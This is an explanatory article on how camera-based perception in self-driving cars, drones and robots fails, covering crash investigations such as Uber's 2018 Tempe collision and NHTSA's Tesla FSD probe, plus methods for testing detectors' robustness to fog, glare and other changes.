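A detector that reports only objects with a probability above 50% will report the person in the city and omit the one on the motorway. If the probabilities are right, this rule makes the fewest errors. But a 17% chance of hitting someone is a good reason to slow down, and the planner cannot act on it if the perception module has removed the object.

The odds may also be wrong, because they come from the training images. If a team photographed people only at crossings, the network may learn that the odds of seeing a person anywhere else are close to zero, and may then fail to recognize one even in clear view. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a person who was walking across the road away from a crossing. Such correlations are most dangerous when they reflect how a team collected its pictures, since they can disappear once the car leaves the streets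 where the pictures were taken.

How much a detector should rely on the background also depends on distance. When a figure is far away, the scene can help with a first guess, and the car still has time to correct it. As the figure grows in the image, its shape should count for more than the scene. A detector that still misses a large, clearly visible person because of the surroundings has learned a shortcut.

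Wrongly adding an obstacle is also usually less dangerous than wrongly dismissing one. If a perception module infers an obstacle from context, such as cars swerving ahead, and none is there, the vehicle may at worst brake unnecessarily, which puts following traffic at risk. If the module uses context to dismiss a real person, the planner may not account for them and the vehicle could hit them. The module can therefore use the scene more freely to add possible obstacles than to dismiss them.

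## How have perception systems failed in service?

A camera records many frames a second, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame may detect them in the next. Most perception modules include a tracker, a program that links an object's detections over time and estimates its speed and direction. Trackers typically start tracking an object only after several detections and drop it after several misses. A recognition error becomes dangerous when it lasts so long that the tracker drops the object or never starts tracking it, and the planner brakes too late.

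### From missed frames to late braking

A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about the same distance to stop, so the planner has to start braking about 14 metres before a pedestrian. If the planner starts half a second late, the car hits the person at about 35 kilometres per hour, and if it starts a full second late, the car hits them without slowing.

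Now suppose the camera takes ten frames in that second, and the detector misses the pedestrian in 10% of frames on average. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing the person in all ten frames is

0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰,

or one in ten billion. If the frames all fail or all succeed together, the probability is 10%.

Even a small amount of shared failure is enough to spoil the first figure. Suppose 1% of encounters happen in a condition in which the detector always fails, such as a low sun behind the pedestrian, and the detector misses 9.1% of frames in all other encounters, independently. The average miss rate per frame is still 10%, but the probability of a complete miss is now

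0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.091¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

That is 100 million times the figure for independent errors. Combining frames helps little when the cause of the error is still there in the next frame, as with the van that a detector always missed from certain angles.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the car's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, while travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

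| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and other | alternately next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
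| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The changing classes did so much harm because, whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the system treated her as a new object with no past movement. It predicted that an object classed as "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane.

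Uber's system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. Uber had also limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly it could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that stopping within these limits would have taken about 40 metres. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the system recognised the emergency, but it had been about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. Correctly predicting the pedestrian's path at that earlier point could have been enough for the car to stop in time, even if the system had still classified her as a bicycle.

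NTSB found that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The system did not assign these pedestrians a destination, although it could predict a crossing from their speed if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. This failure resembles that of a detector that has learned to expect people only at zebra crossings, but NTSB traced the fault to the system's design, and its report does not show that a network had learned the association from images.

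There is therefore little evidence that learned visual features were to blame. The sensors worked, since radar and lidar both detected her and the system reported no sensor faults. Classification clearly failed, but nearly all the recorded labels came from lidar, so they are weak evidence of how the camera network performed. The classifier may not have been trained on people pushing bicycles at night, but only an inventory of its training data could confirm this. There is stronger evidence that the tracking and braking rules were causes.

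The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the collision. She was looking down 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, among other factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they probably overstate how well the system would have performed.

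Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the object is reclassified. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's own estimate, and it does not isolate the effect of better recognition because the company had made several changes.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

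The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes the car under the driver's supervision. FSD uses cameras alone, with no radar or lidar as a backup. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added what it calls degradation detection, a runtime monitor that is meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

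NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in reduced visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closed that stage on 18 March 2026, reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

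On the same day, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and will also examine six more recent incidents. Tesla had started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is also concerned about the updated version, and in March it did not yet know which cars were using it.

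Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The technique may save detail that ordinary image processing would discard, though not detail that the sensor never recorded. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, the agency asked Tesla for its tests of the technique. It also asked for:

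- the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare;
- the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the monitor's training and test data, and the monitor's counts of correct and incorrect outputs;
- material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system;
- the reasons for a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

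These answers, due on 12 August 2026, could separate causes that cannot be distinguished from the published crash summaries. For example, if the system detects a car in fog at 80 metres but classifies it only at 30, the image contains some information that the classifier fails to use. If it detects nothing until 30 metres, the camera may be the limit. A shortage of glare examples in training would suggest a problem with the data. It is also unclear from the summaries how much the drivers contributed. NHTSA writes that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system or that they were expected to intervene.

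The defect that NHTSA alleges concerns the monitor and its warnings. Confirming it would not explain why the cameras and network failed to detect the vehicles ahead. In the letter, the agency also asks whether the company's public statements match the system's abilities, including a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". That amounts to claiming an operational design domain with no limits on weather or light.

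In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as in progress.

Tesla has also faced complaints about cars that brake unnecessarily. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed the evaluation on the day of the letter, citing the low demonstrated hazard. Requiring stronger evidence before the car brakes can reduce false alarms, but the car then reacts later to real obstacles or misses more of them. NHTSA has therefore asked Tesla which FSD updates aimed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased missed detections.

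### Pedestrian braking and reflective clothing

Unlike crash investigators, experimenters on a test track can change one thing at a time. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests of automatic braking in three 2023 cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Each car drove at 25 miles per hour in the dark towards an adult-sized dummy crossing its path. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, like those on road workers' outfits. The crossing was unlit, lit to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

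The Subaru Forester stopped in time in every run but one. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The following figures are the average speed reductions for the CR-V and CX-5 with low-beam headlamps.

| Car | Crossing lit at | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | no lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
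| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | no lighting | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither car slowed for a dummy wearing the strips, which help human drivers recognise a moving person. With 20 lux on the crossing, the Mazda lost 84% of its speed for a dummy in black and none for the same dummy with strips added. The light, the speed and the dummy were the same, so the strips must have caused the difference. None of the crash investigations could establish a cause this firmly.

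IIHS says it is unclear why the strips had this effect. A lack of light cannot explain it, since the strips reflect light back towards the headlamps. They may be bright enough to saturate part of the image, which would be a fault of the camera or its exposure control. The detector's training data may also include few people who appear at night as a pattern of bright moving bars. The braking logic could also contribute if the system detects a person but with too little confidence to brake. Separating these explanations would require the camera images and the detector's scores, which cannot be inferred from the car's speed.

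Some other results also count against a simple shortage of light as the explanation. The Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10, and the Mazda slowed slightly less for it as the lighting increased. The Forester's near-perfect result shows that a production car can handle all these outfits, at least with this dummy at this speed.

Comparing cars with different sensors doesn't isolate the sensor's effect either. IIHS tested eight small SUVs for *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*. The SUVs used one camera, two cameras, a camera with radar, or radar alone, but each came from a different manufacturer, so their software and headlamps also differed.

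The track results fit IIHS's findings on real crashes. Pedestrian braking systems reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones of the same model hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. The first collision happened at about 09:49, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that reproduces National Transportation Safety Board records. The crane operator had stopped work and was examining the damage when the second drone struck the stationary boom.

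According to NTSB Reports, Amazon's ground crew had scanned for obstructions from a rooftop at 06:58 and found none, but the crane went up between 07:30 and 08:00. The crew's next scan was due around midday. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the operator estimated the crane's height at just over 197 feet. Amazon has since added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to DroneDJ.

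The factual record supports a failure of the inspection schedule, because nobody checked the route after the crane went up. It does not establish what the drones' sensors recorded, whether their software detected the boom or how it chose their path, so the collisions cannot be attributed to learned features. The second collision does illustrate how drones in a fleet can share a failure. If each drone had a 10% chance of hitting the crane and the two chances were independent, both would hit it 1% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent for two aircraft with the same design and the same outdated information about obstructions.

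### Tracing a crash to perception

Investigators first have to establish whether the automated system was in control. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator fully. That crash is not evidence of a recognition failure, although it might appear in a list of crashes involving Autopilot. In October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was in use or that there was any problem with the cameras' view.

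If the system was in control, investigators need the video and the system's internal records: the sensor data, detected objects, tracks, planned path and alerts. They can then replay the recording and correct one output at a time. In the Tempe case, they could replace the changing labels with "pedestrian" and see whether the rest of the software stops the car. Separately, they could leave the labels wrong but preserve the tracking history. If each correction alone prevents the collision, both faults were necessary for it, and it can't be attributed to a single component.

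Statistics based on official causes can leave out perception failures. The Tempe crash would count as operator distraction, although the perception software had failed for more than four seconds before anyone needed to intervene. Counting every crash of an automated car as a perception failure would be just as misleading.

### Why a crash count is not a failure rate

Nine crashes in reduced visibility are enough to justify an investigation, but they do not show how often FSD fails. A failure rate needs a measure of exposure:

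rate = number of crashes / miles driven in the same conditions.

Nine crashes would be one per 111,000 miles if FSD had driven 1 million miles in glare, fog and dust, but one per 111 million miles if it had driven 1 billion. The number of vehicles in the investigation, 3.2 million, can't replace mileage in this calculation, because many owners may rarely use FSD or never use it in fog.

NHTSA believes the crash count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes. Even if the count were complete and the mileage known, nine crashes would be too few to estimate the crash rate precisely, since they are compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same distance.

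Tesla publishes mileage figures for FSD as a whole. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) cites 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision for cars using FSD, about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and, by Tesla's estimate, about 699,000 for the average US car. Cars using FSD therefore travelled seven or eight times as far per major collision as the average car, and 2.4 to 2.7 times as far as the manually driven Teslas. Both comparisons favour FSD, but drivers may use it on easier roads or take over when visibility is poor, and a supervising driver prevents some of the collisions that the software would otherwise cause.

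Like average accuracy, an overall crash rate can hide a dangerous condition. If 1% of miles are driven in poor visibility and the crash rate there is ten times the rate in good visibility, the overall rate is only 9% higher than the rate in good visibility. Differences in roads and drivers could easily obscure an increase that small.

In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by driving mode and car model. These figures would provide part of the missing denominator, but NHTSA doesn't ask for mileage by visibility, and the fatal crash happened before July 2024. Uber's records have a similar gap. Its test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but that total doesn't show how often they had encountered a person crossing at night, away from a crosswalk, with a bicycle.

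## How are perception components tested for invariance before release?

Developers need to know before release whether a detector fails in rare conditions, such as by missing people in fog, but ordinary driving provides few examples. They create more by altering photographs or simulating scenes. For a few kinds of change, they can also prove that no change within a stated range alters the network's output.

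### Adding fog to a photograph

A metamorphic test changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. It needs no label because it compares two of the network's own answers. Suppose a team has a clear photograph in which its detector finds a pedestrian, and wants to know what fog would do. A simple model of fog replaces each pixel value v with

t × v + (1 − t) × A,

where A is the brightness of the fog and t is the share of the scene's light that gets through. The earlier example, in which fog turned values of 20 and 60 into 92 and 96, corresponds to t = 0.1 and A = 100.

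Adding fog to an image does not move the pedestrian, so the detector should draw its box in the same place. Suppose the original box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the box in the foggy image is shifted four pixels to the right, with its bottom edge 10 pixels higher. The two boxes share 36 × 90 = 3,240 pixels and together cover 4,360, so their overlap is 3,240 / 4,360, or about 0.74. If the team requires at least 0.7, the detector passes. If thicker fog leaves only the top half of the original box, the overlap is 0.5 and the detector fails. It also fails if it draws no box.

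As with any test of invariance alone, a detector that misses the pedestrian in both pictures passes. A detector can also fail for missing someone no camera system could detect, because very thick fog hides the person completely. The artificial fog may also be unrealistic. In real fog, t falls with distance, so a filter that adds the same haze everywhere obscures nearby people too much and distant ones too little.

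Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, brought this kind of testing to networks that steer a car directly from camera images. They applied nine changes, including fog, rain, blur and small rotations, to pictures from a public driving challenge, and tested three of its leading entries: Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch. Because a car can steer safely at slightly different angles, they allowed some error:

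(θ̂ − θₜ)² ≤ λ × MSE.

Here θ̂ is the human-labelled steering angle, θₜ is the network's angle for the altered picture, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures. Unlike a purely metamorphic test, this version uses labels. The number of reported errors depended heavily on the tolerance λ.

| λ | Fog | Rain | Simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 23,391 |
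| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 3 |

At λ = 5, the total was 6,339 errors, including 820 from combined changes. Tian and colleagues judged 130 of the 6,339 to be false alarms. But λ = 5 is a generous tolerance, because Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06 on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees, so an error of up to √(5 × 0.06) ≈ 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees, would still pass.

For simple image changes, Tian and colleagues counted errors only if the change left the network's average error close to its original level. They wanted to exclude cases such as large rotations, in which the correct steering angle may change. But this rule would also exclude a harmless change that the network consistently handles badly.

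Retraining Epoch on some of the artificial pictures cut its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The test pictures came from the same filters, so the improvement may not carry over to real weather. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) reports that the developers of a rival tool objected that such filters cannot simulate complex weather.

A team can test a model at every step of a shift or rotation instead of at a few. Zhao, Matsuzawa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO*, plot a model's error at each step. A perfectly equivariant detector gives a flat plot, while one that misses people near the edge of the frame has high error there. In their illustration, the detector that fails near the edge has the slightly better average score. Such plots cover only changes that a program can make to the pixels.

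### Scoring a standard set of corruptions

Each team can choose its own changes and tolerances for metamorphic tests, which makes results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which standardizes both. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities, and counts any wrong class as a failure.

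Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an early CNN. If E(s) is a network's error rate at severity s, its corruption error is

CE = Σ E(s) / Σ E_AlexNet(s), with both sums over the five severities.

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. The network's corruption error (CE) for fog is the ratio of the sums, 250/400, or 62.5%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average CE over all 15 corruptions.

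A network can get a good mCE just by being accurate on clear pictures, so the relative version subtracts the error on clear pictures at every severity. If that error is 20% for the network and 40% for AlexNet, the sums become 150 and 200, and the relative score is 75%. The network is better than AlexNet on both measures, but its advantage is smaller on the relative one, which counts only the error added by fog.

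Hendrycks and Dietterich's results show the same effect more strongly.

| Network | Error on clear images | mCE | CE for brightness | CE for fog | CE for glass blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 68 | 75 | 98 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 57 | 66 | 89 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on uncorrupted images, but its mean corruption error (mCE) was only 23% lower. By the relative mCE, which measures how much error rises under corruption, robustness declined from AlexNet to the ResNets. The mCE also weights all 15 corruptions equally, although fog is more common than frosted glass in road-camera images.

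A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which the picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or brightening. Its main score is the probability that the predicted class changes between neighbouring frames. This score is more relevant to tracking. Uber's software, for example, discarded an object's history whenever its class changed.

ImageNet-C was meant for networks that had not trained on its corruptions, but models trained on web pictures have already seen them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found noisy, blurred and foggy pictures in LAION-400M, so a high ImageNet-C score may reflect familiarity with these corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones. To make unfamiliar pictures, they used six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with stickers.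 Models with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on these. The best models still matched or outperformed the best of 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 classes.

ImageNet-C remains a rough check of whether a car's network can handle fog, even if the network trained on foggy pictures, because how it gained that ability doesn't matter on the road. It is weak evidence of how the network will handle conditions that nobody anticipated. LAION-C tests for unfamiliar conditions more directly, but it includes images, such as mosaics of tiles, that don't resemble real roads.

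### What a person can still recognise

Neither kind of test determines how much fog a detector should tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, base the limit on human performance, so a change that does not affect people's recognition should not affect the network's either.

They first needed a common scale for changes as different as frost and blur. An existing measure, visual information fidelity (VIF), estimates how much of a picture's visual information survives a change. They define

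visual change = 1 − VIF,

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture. They then showed pictures to about 2,000 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether the picture contained a car. For each of eight changes, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, with five answers per picture. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

To find the limit, Hu and colleagues sorted the pictures by visual change, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find the point at which people became significantly less accurate than they were on the originals. For ImageNet pictures, that point was a visual change of 0.98 for blur, 0.84 for frost, 0.77 for contrast and 0.48 for altered colours. People therefore tolerated nearly the largest possible blur but only about half the range of colour changes.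 The limits differed for the small pictures of CIFAR-10, so a team would need new measurements for its own cameras and scenes.

Within these limits, the network must be at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. A second requirement, consistency, has its own limit. Within it, the network must keep its original answer as often as it does after a barely noticeable change. Checking consistency needs no labels and can reveal faults that the accuracy check misses. In one test with compressed CIFAR-10 pictures, one network ranked second of seven for accuracy but last for consistency.

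None of the 13 networks in the study met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the result is less alarming than it sounds. A network passes the accuracy requirement if

D + 1.645 × σ ≤ 0,

where D is its loss of accuracy and σ is the uncertainty of that estimate. For ResNet-50 with added noise, D was 0.0045 and σ was 0.0061, which gives 0.0145. With this σ, a network would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clear ones. ResNet-50 was already right on 99.53% of the clear ones, so even a perfect score on the noisy pictures would have failed. Larger test batches would reduce σ, and a small permitted loss would make the requirement achievable.

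The size of the losses is more informative than the number of failures. Losses were about 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for the ImageNet networks and 0.8 to 8 points for those trained on CIFAR-10. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) also tests the full range of visible change, and finds a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur. This finding differs from LAION-C's, probably because the two used different distortions and models.

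Human recognition is a sensible minimum, but not always enough. Ollikka and colleagues' experiment with unusual poses showed that a 200-millisecond glimpse underestimates what an attentive driver can recognise. Drivers also fail to see some pedestrians on dark roads, and a car that only matched human drivers would hit the same people. Hu and colleagues' scale covers only changes that degrade a picture, so it cannot set a limit for a new viewpoint, which leaves the picture just as sharp.

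### Counting combinations of conditions

These tests vary one condition at a time, but a real camera may have a scratched lens and face a low sun at once. Situation coverage divides the operational design domain into combinations of conditions and measures the share that the tests include. An untested combination counts as a gap, even if the network would have handled it correctly.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies situation coverage to faults that affect a car's camera. It lists 22 factors in five groups and gives each factor two or three states, such as no, light or heavy scratching. Experts then rule out combinations that cannot occur, which leaves the following grids.

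| Group | Example | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation | misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | scratches or dirt | 108 |
| Environment | low light | 12 |
| Other vehicle systems | distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

Each row of a grid becomes part of a requirement, for example that the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead under the conditions in that row. The proposal includes no test results. Its five grids contain only 252 combinations in total because they are kept separate, whereas combining them would give about 81 million. As a result, no row contains both a scratched lens and low light, which are in different grids.

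The numbers grow quickly even for a short list. Suppose a team chooses six factors, such as light, weather, distance, posture, viewing angle and background, with five values each. The number of combinations is

5⁶ = 15,625.

With 100 pictures for each, the team would need more than 1.5 million labelled pictures. (How many pictures a claim about failure rates really needs is a separate matter.)

Pairwise testing reduces the number by requiring only that every two values of different factors occur together at least once. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 375 to cover. One test covers 15 of them, which means that at least 25 tests are necessary. In this case, 25 are also enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 4, choose a and b from the same range, and set the six factors to

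a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

keeping only the remainder after division by five. For a = 1 and b = 2, the test uses the values 1, 2, 3, 0, 2 and 4. The 25 choices of a and b include every pair exactly once. With 100 pictures per test, the team needs 2,500 pictures instead of 1.5 million.

The saving depends on one or two conditions being enough to cause a failure. Suppose instead that the detector fails only on people who are crouching and seen from behind at dusk. Six factors have 2,500 combinations of three values, and 25 tests can cover at most 500 of them, so the chance of including this one is at most 20%. The experiments on missing combinations make such failures plausible.

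A count of tested conditions covers only the factors that the team listed. Shahbeigi and colleagues' list, for example, excludes reflections that make a camera record ghost objects. Similarly, a pedestrian grid that divided clothing into dark and light would have missed reflective strips, and two of the three cars in the IIHS tests never slowed for a pedestrian wearing them.

### Counting active units instead

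Neuron coverage avoids the need to list conditions by looking inside the network. It is

units activated by at least one test image / all units in the network.

DeepTest, by Tian and colleagues, measures coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of test pictures activates. A unit counts as activated if its scaled output exceeds 0.2. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. DeepTest applies randomly chosen pairs of changes to a picture, keeps any result that activates new units, and alters that picture again. Starting from 100 pictures, this raised coverage from 46% to 88% for part of Chauffeur and from 25% to 51% for Epoch.

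The evidence that higher coverage means better testing is weak. Tian and colleagues found that coverage correlated with the steering angle, but the correlation was strong only for Epoch (0.78) and weak for Chauffeur (−0.10) and Rambo (−0.11). With many images, even a correlation of 0.1 is statistically significant, and a correlation with the steering angle does not show that coverage is related to errors. They compared guided and unguided changes by the coverage achieved, so the comparison does not show whether guided search finds more errors for the same number of images.

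Their counts also suggest that a network can reach high coverage and still have many faults. In the largest of Rambo's three subnetworks, the 100 original pictures alone activated 97% of the units, so the search could raise coverage only slightly. Yet Rambo accounted for 4,854 of the 6,339 reported errors.

Neuron coverage is too coarse to detect a lack of invariance. The unit described earlier responded strongly to a car model in four viewing bands and hardly at all in the fifth. A single picture from any of those four bands is enough to mark the unit as covered, and testing the fifth band then doesn't change the count. Situation coverage at least shows that nobody tested the fifth band, so the team knows which pictures to collect.

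### Simulation and the search for failures

In all these tests, the images stay the same whatever the network does. In a simulator, the system's actions affect the images it receives next, so a team can measure whether a late detection leads to a collision. The input to a simulator test is a description of a scene, and a failure is an event such as a collision or an unfinished task.

Because most random scenes are easy, developers often search for difficult ones. They might keep the scenes in which the car comes closest to a pedestrian, alter them slightly and repeat. Tian and colleagues describe an earlier tool that searched this way for critical situations in a system that warns drivers of pedestrians they can hardly see. Such a search can find faults efficiently, but it can't estimate how common they are. If 50 of 1,000 searched scenes end in a collision, that 5% is not the failure rate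 on the road, because the search concentrated on dangerous scenes.

*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models on household tasks with simulated robot arms. Over about 196,000 attempts, it hid, delayed or contradicted what the cameras recorded, or changed the scene. Without interference, the models succeeded 92.5% to 98.8% of the time.

When the experimenters masked the object that the robot was supposed to pick up, the models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of attempts, apparently because they had learned where the object usually was. When another object was in that place and the target was elsewhere, success fell from 97.2% to 22.3% for π0.5 and from 98.8% to 4.8% for FastWAM. Testing only with masking would have made these models look robust, even though they were partly ignoring the object.

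To check the simulation, the experimenters ran 200 attempts on a real robot arm. They tested two models on two tasks, with ten attempts per condition, and reported success rates as percentages. One of the models, LaWAM, also predicts how the scene will change. The robot had a camera on its wrist and an outside camera, and the real tests disturbed only the outside camera's view or the scene.

| Condition | π0.5, simulated | π0.5, real tasks | LaWAM, simulated | LaWAM, real tasks |
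|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 97.2 | 100 and 100 | 98.5 | 80 and 80 |
| Outside camera missing | 43.3 | 0 and 10 | 0.9 | 0 and 0 |
| Target hidden from one camera | 56.8 | 30 and 0 | 61.3 | 0 and 0 |
| Other object in target's place | 22.3 | 10 and 0 | 14.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Outside camera delayed | 21.4 | 20 and 100 | 10.0 | 30 and 40 |

The simulation mostly identified the right weaknesses but predicted their severity poorly. With the target hidden from one camera, the simulated models succeeded more than half the time, while the real robot succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts. With a delayed camera, π0.5 did much better on one real task than in simulation. The comparison is rough because the simulated figures average over 40 tasks and several versions of each change. Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate, since a robot that truly succeeds 26% of the time would fail all ten about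 5% of the time.

For a release decision, it matters more whether a system that passes in simulation also passes in reality. The real-world tests provide little evidence of this, because all four disturbances had already caused many failures in simulation. *LIBERO-VPro* also doesn't vary lighting or weather, and the differences between simulated and real streets may not be the same as those between simulated and real kitchens.

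### Proving that no value in a range changes the answer

The tests described so far sample a limited number of cases. Formal verification proves that a trained network gives the same answer for one image under every change within a stated range. This guarantee is narrower than invariance by construction.

Take a tiny network that reports a person if 3x₁ − 2x₂ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are pixel values. For values of 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 1.0. Now let the brightness of both pixels change by the same amount β, anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. The result becomes

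3(0.6 + β) − 2(0.4 + β) = 1 + β,

which is never below 0.8, so no brightness in this range changes the answer.

A verifier cannot write out the result of a large network so simply, so it calculates the range of values each unit can take and passes these ranges from layer to layer. If it treats the two pixels as independent, x₁ can fall to 0.4 while x₂ rises to 0.6, and the lowest result is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The proof then fails even though the answer is safe, because the calculation includes pictures that no change in brightness could produce. These overestimates accumulate over layers. Rotations are harder still because each pixel becomes a mixture of its neighbours that changes with the angle, and a verifier may have to split the range of angles into many small steps.

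Tian and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no existing method could verify a wide range of properties for networks of practical size. In 2022, Hu and colleagues wrote that robustness checks, including verification, were still limited to changes that people can barely perceive, although their participants tolerated much more visible changes from frost and blur.

Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks because it needs only their answers. It adds random changes to a picture, runs the network on each version and takes the most common answer. Suppose the random brightness changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the versions, greater than one half, gives the answer "person". The majority answer then stays the same for any brightness change smaller than

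σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 20 grey levels and p = 0.95, the guaranteed range is 1.645 × 20 ≈ 33 levels in either direction.

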